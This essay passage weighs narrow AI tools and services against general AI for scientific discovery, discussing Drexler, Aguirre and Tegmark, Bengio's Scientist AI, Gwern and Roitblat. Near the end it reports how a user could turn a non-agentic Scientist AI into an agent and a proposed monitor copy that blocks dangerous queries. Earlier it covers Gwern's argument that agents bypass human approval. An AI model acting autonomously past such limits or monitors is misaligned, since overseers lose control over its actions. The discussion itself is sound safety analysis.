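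Drexler suggests matching tasks with services by a method that online shops already use to find a product among billions. A network turns each task and each service into a long list of numbers, placing similar ones close together, and the program picks the service nearest the task. This should work well for tasks that resemble earlier ones. A task that needs a concept nobody has applied to it may have no useful service nearby, and the system would then depend on the services that build new services. Drexler acknowledged in 2019 that people still had to define the search space for automated searches for better networks, and he expected this to continue for some time.

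He argues that machines will eventually take over this work too, because advances in AI will allow them to take over every human task bit by bit, and developing AI consists of human tasks. The conclusion follows, but the first premise already counts creative leaps among the tasks that machines will take over, so the argument can't be used to show that they will.

The comparison with human organisations better supports the idea that narrow systems could stand in for general intelligence. Companies and laboratories divide work among specialists, which lets them do things no individual could. Drexler sees little to gain from merging the daily work of an organic chemist, a financial manager and a mechanical engineer. Neural networks sometimes divide their work too. In a Google translation system from 2017, one component sent each piece of a sentence to a few small networks chosen from thousands,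 which specialised during training without anyone assigning them subjects. But the specialists in a company are people with general intelligence, so a chemist can usually tell when an instruction makes no sense, even if it concerns someone else's speciality.

### Tools, and a scientist without goals

The physicists Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark want developers to build *tool AI*, systems that remain under human control, instead of general AI that acts for itself. Aguirre sees the greatest danger in systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. A system that lacks at least one of these is easier to manage. AlphaFold is very capable but narrow, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a program that only answers questions could be general but passive. He thinks such tools could provide nearly everything people want from AI by helping the scientists we already have.

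Narrowness is therefore only one of several ways to make a tool. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, choose a different one. They divide agency into intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and the pursuit of goals, and argue that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe. Their proposed *Scientist AI* would keep the intelligence, have no goals, and act only by estimating probabilities. One part of it generates theories to explain the data, and another answers questions by averaging over the theories. In simplified form, each theory T receives a weight that depends on its length L(T) in bits and on how probable it makes the data D:

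weight of T ∝ 2^(−L(T)) · P(D given T)

Ten extra bits reduce a theory's weight by a factor of 1,024, so the longer theory has to make the data more than 1,024 times as probable to come out ahead. This method again treats discovery as compression, but it has an advantage over a search that keeps only the current best theory, because it can keep several. In 1913, when several theories of gravity competed, a system using this method could have given each some weight and waited for evidence.

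The length of a theory also depends on the language it is written in. Curved spacetime needs a long explanation in the vocabulary of Newtonian mechanics, but a much shorter one if curvature is already a basic term. Bengio and colleagues say the choice of language is still an open question. Whoever chooses the language may also be making much of the creative leap.

A Scientist AI could also plan research without carrying it out. It would look for experiments whose results should best distinguish between the remaining theories. People would perform the experiments, and the results would be added to the data. Suppose two theories are equally likely. If both predict the same result, the experiment can't distinguish between them. If one theory gives a positive result a 90% chance and the other gives it 10%, the experiment supplies about 0.53 bits of information on average, roughly half of the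 one bit needed to determine which theory is right.

Bengio and colleagues think narrow versions might be enough for much of science, at least for now, because most investigations stay within one field. For problems that need a more creative, generalist approach, they suggest training the narrow system with help from a more powerful general one. That would still avoid an autonomous agent, but it would require somebody to build a generally intelligent system first. The methods also needed much more development in 2025, when researchers had tried them only on short theories in particular domains, with networks much smaller than the leading models.

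### Open-ended problems as closed-ended ones with more factors

Another argument for narrow systems is that open-ended problems are not different in kind from closed-ended ones. Nobody can consider everything, so anyone who works on an open-ended problem considers a limited number of factors and actions. The problem is then closed-ended, except that new information keeps arriving and changes which solutions would work. A system that handles closed-ended problems well should therefore be able to handle open-ended ones if it can take enough factors into account.

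But the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of factors. With 20 yes-or-no factors there are about a million combinations, and with 60 there are about 10¹⁸. For a problem such as making an economy grow, the possible actions include almost anything a person could do. A system that could search all of these well would be at least as general as a person, so it would not be a narrow substitute for general intelligence.

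Including more factors also doesn't provide a way to measure success. A program can use every known property of a building plot, but those properties don't show whether the owner would prefer a large kitchen or a large garden. In science, the missing test is often a judgement about which question is worth years of work. The argument is more convincing for problems that have a clear test but involve too many factors for a person to keep in mind, such as designing a wing or a chip.

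### What a tool gives up

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools, which only recommend actions, will lose out to agents, which also carry them out. A route planner is a tool, and a car that drives itself along the route is an agent.

Part of the argument is economic. A person who has to approve every step becomes the slowest part of the process. If people account for half of the delay in a financial trade, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. People may also stop adding anything useful. In chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, the human players chose most of the moves at first. From around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided the games, including clicks on the wrong square.

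The other part concerns learning, where an agent can save a lot of effort by choosing well which data to collect, how long to think and what to try next. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest effective dose of a drug among 1,000 possible doses, and every higher dose also works. It needs about 1,000 tests if it has to plan them all in advance, but only ten if it can choose each test after seeing the last result, because it can start in the middle and discard half of the remaining doses each time.

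But a program can make these choices without being allowed to act on them. It can recommend the middle dose, a person can run the test, and the laboratory still needs only ten tests. Bengio and colleagues' plan for experiments works this way. The program gets the same information more slowly, and how much the delay matters depends on the task. A day's wait for approval is trivial in a clinical trial that lasts two years, but self-play takes millions of games, and a human check on each move would make training impossible.

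Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as capable as the best tool. An agent can choose not to act and then do whatever the tool does. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps, and it doesn't show how large the advantage is.

Even if agents have a large advantage, they don't have to be general. AlphaZero had a large advantage over AlphaFold because it produced its own training games, but it could only play board games. Gwern's argument is therefore a good reason to expect narrow agents to outperform narrow tools, but a much weaker one to expect general systems to outperform narrow ones.

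### Who divides the work

A collection of narrow systems needs someone to decide what each should do. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, points out that people usually turn a messy problem into a well-structured one before a computer starts on it. With climate change, for example, somebody first has to decide whether to cut emissions, remove carbon from the air or build flood barriers. A program may then find the best barrier for Venice, although raising the city might have been the better plan.

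Roitblat lists 17 things that people contribute when a language model solves a problem, including the training data, the design of the network, the choice of problem and the prompt. The only machine contribution he lists is the adjustment of the network's parameters. This understates the machine's share, because everything the model learns is in those adjustments. But prompts can matter. In a medical study he describes, a language model seemed to diagnose patients better than physicians who could use the same model. The researchers had spent considerable time refining the model's prompt, while the physicians wrote theirs in a few minutes.

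A puzzle that Roitblat discusses shows how dividing a problem badly can hide its solution. The task is to decide whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the 62 squares left when two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard. A manager could split the possible arrangements among 1,000 programs. Each would search its share perfectly and report that nothing worked, but none would discover why. The dominoes cannot cover the board because each one covers one square of each colour, while the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. This argument works on a board of any even size, whereas the manager would have to repeat the search for each size.

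The proofs of 2026 contradict Roitblat's claim that language models could report such insights only if people had already published them. But they don't show that a system divided by task would have had the same insights. In the unit distance case, OpenAI gave the whole problem to one broadly trained model, which could change its approach without needing anyone to change how the work was divided.

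Drexler can reply that a service could both divide the work and criticise the division, since these are tasks like any other. But it would have to know enough about each part to recognise when the parts were badly chosen. The manager in the domino puzzle needed to know about colours, which appeared in nobody's instructions. The more unusual the problem, the harder it is to predict what knowledge such a service will need, so at least this part of the collection would probably need broad knowledge.

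Experience in AI development, Drexler's central example, suggests that dividing and directing work is harder to automate than doing it. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. These were broadly trained models, and narrow ones would presumably need more direction. The 88% figure is limited evidence, though, because a person may have steered a change only by saying what the new code was for, rather than by correcting a model that had gone wrong.

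### A drug project, step by step

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes a simple use of a tool AI in medicine. The program learns from chemical structures labelled by whether they became useful drugs, then picks out promising new ones for doctors to test in trials. Drexler divides biomedical research much more finely, into tasks such as modelling biological systems, carrying out experiments, managing projects and allocating money. He thinks different AI systems could automate and coordinate all the technical and managerial tasks, while regulators and citizens kept oversight.

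The table below shows roughly how a team seeking a drug to slow a kidney disease might divide up the project at the end of 2026. The details would vary between laboratories.

| Step | Are the goal and test fixed beforehand? | Who mainly does it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the disease and decide what would count as a useful treatment | No | People |
| Propose a protein that might drive the disease | Partly | People, with a broadly trained model searching the literature |
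| Predict the protein's shape | Yes | A narrow system such as AlphaFold |
| Rank molecules by how well they should bind to it | Yes | Narrow systems |
| Write software to analyse the measurements | Yes | A broadly trained model, with a person steering |
| Make the best molecules and test them in cells | Yes | People, with laboratory machines |
| Explain why a molecule that binds well has no effect | No | People, with a broadly trained model suggesting explanations |
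| Test the drug in patients | Yes | Physicians |
| Decide whether the benefits outweigh the side effects | Partly | Regulators, physicians and patients |

The narrow systems do valuable work in the middle of the project, but their usefulness depends on the choice of protein. AlphaFold predicts the shape of an irrelevant protein as readily as that of the right one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team picks the right protein 20% of the time and that five later steps each succeed 95% of the time. The project then succeeds about 15% of the time. Perfecting all five later steps would raise this to 20%, whereas doubling the team's chance of picking the right protein would raise it to 31%. Excellent narrow systems may therefore improve a project's results only slightly.

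Choosing the protein is also the step where a creative leap would be most useful, such as connecting the disease with a process that nobody had thought relevant to the kidneys. A leap could also help explain why a molecule binds well but has no effect. The liver may destroy it before it reaches the kidneys, the test cells may differ from those in patients, or the explanation of the disease may be wrong. Unlike a system trained only on binding, a broadly trained model can suggest these possibilities, though it may not be able to identify which one deserves a year of work.

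People may come to do less of these steps themselves. In ARIA's virtual worlds, language models already did much of this work, divided among several roles. This resembles Drexler's division of labour and is evidence that research can be divided into bounded tasks. But the same broadly trained model played every role, so the result is not evidence that narrow systems could perform all of those tasks.

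### Specialists and generalists at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, allows a rare comparison of AI systems on one kind of closed-ended task. It has six problems worth seven points each. The Indian Express' *When machines do math* gives the leading AI systems' scores.

| Year | Systems | Score out of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, both specialised | 28 |
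| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think and an OpenAI model, both general | 35 |
| 2026 | Several general models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 | 42 |

In 2024 Google DeepMind divided the problems between two systems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and AlphaProof solved two problems in algebra and one in number theory. Neither solved the two problems in combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangement. People had also translated the problems into a formal language for the systems. A year later Gemini Deep Think read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, so nobody had to translate the problems or decide which system should get each one. In 2026 GPT-5.6 solved all six problems in a single attempt without human guidance.

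These scores show that a system can excel at a specialised task, even one with a strict test of success, without being specialised itself. A few years earlier, it would have been reasonable to expect that only a specialised system could do this, because a network that uses part of its capacity for poetry and law has less left for algebra. The scores do not isolate the effect of broad training, however, since the problems change every year and the later models also benefited from other advances.

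The case for specialised systems is stronger where the data are unlike ordinary text, as with protein structures, or where a program can generate unlimited data itself, as in Go. A narrow system may also be much cheaper to run than a large language model, which matters when a laboratory has to rank a billion molecules.

### Limiting the task or limiting the knowledge

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing limits on the tasks a system performs with limits on what it knows. Drexler uses translation to separate the two. The task has clear boundaries, since one text goes in and another comes out. But a good translator of a chemistry textbook needs to know chemistry, and a good translator of novels needs to know about sport, history and people's motives. Adding this knowledge improves the translation without broadening the task.

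The knowledge may also take fewer parameters to store than one would expect. Drexler describes a Google network that learned to translate between 12 pairs of languages. It had no more parameters than a network for a single pair, yet its translations were nearly as good as those of the best single-pair networks. Sentences with the same meaning produced similar activity in the network whatever their language, which suggests that the language pairs could share much of what it learned.

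For creative leaps, the evidence favours limiting a system's task but not its knowledge. The unit distance proof used a theory about towers of number fields to answer a question about points in a plane. A system trained only on plane geometry would have had to invent that theory. The task was still closed-ended, because the problem had a fixed statement and experts could check the answer.

Combining specialist systems might produce the same result, but nobody knows in advance which ones to combine. With 50 fields, there are 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Melanie Matchett Wood made the same point about teams of mathematicians. Drexler's method of matching tasks to similar services would not obviously help either, because the useful field seemed to have little to do with the question. A model that has read about all 50 fields can at least try unlikely pairs without anyone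 having to choose them first.

A narrow system may still be able to make creative leaps. Mario Krenn's program, which was limited to optical experiments, seems to have made one, but the parts it needed were already in its toolbox, and it could not have borrowed an idea from biology.

A limit on a system's tasks is easier to remove than a limit on its knowledge. A Go program can't design a weapon because it lacks the knowledge, but a broadly trained model used only for geometry may well be able to do other things. Bengio and colleagues point out that a user could turn even their Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next, carrying out the answers and reporting the results. They propose using a second copy of the system to block dangerous questions and answers, and say that laws and treaties would also be necessary. Keeping a system ignorant would remove much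 of what makes breakthroughs possible, so people who want the breakthroughs without the risks would have to rely mainly on controlling how a knowledgeable system is used.
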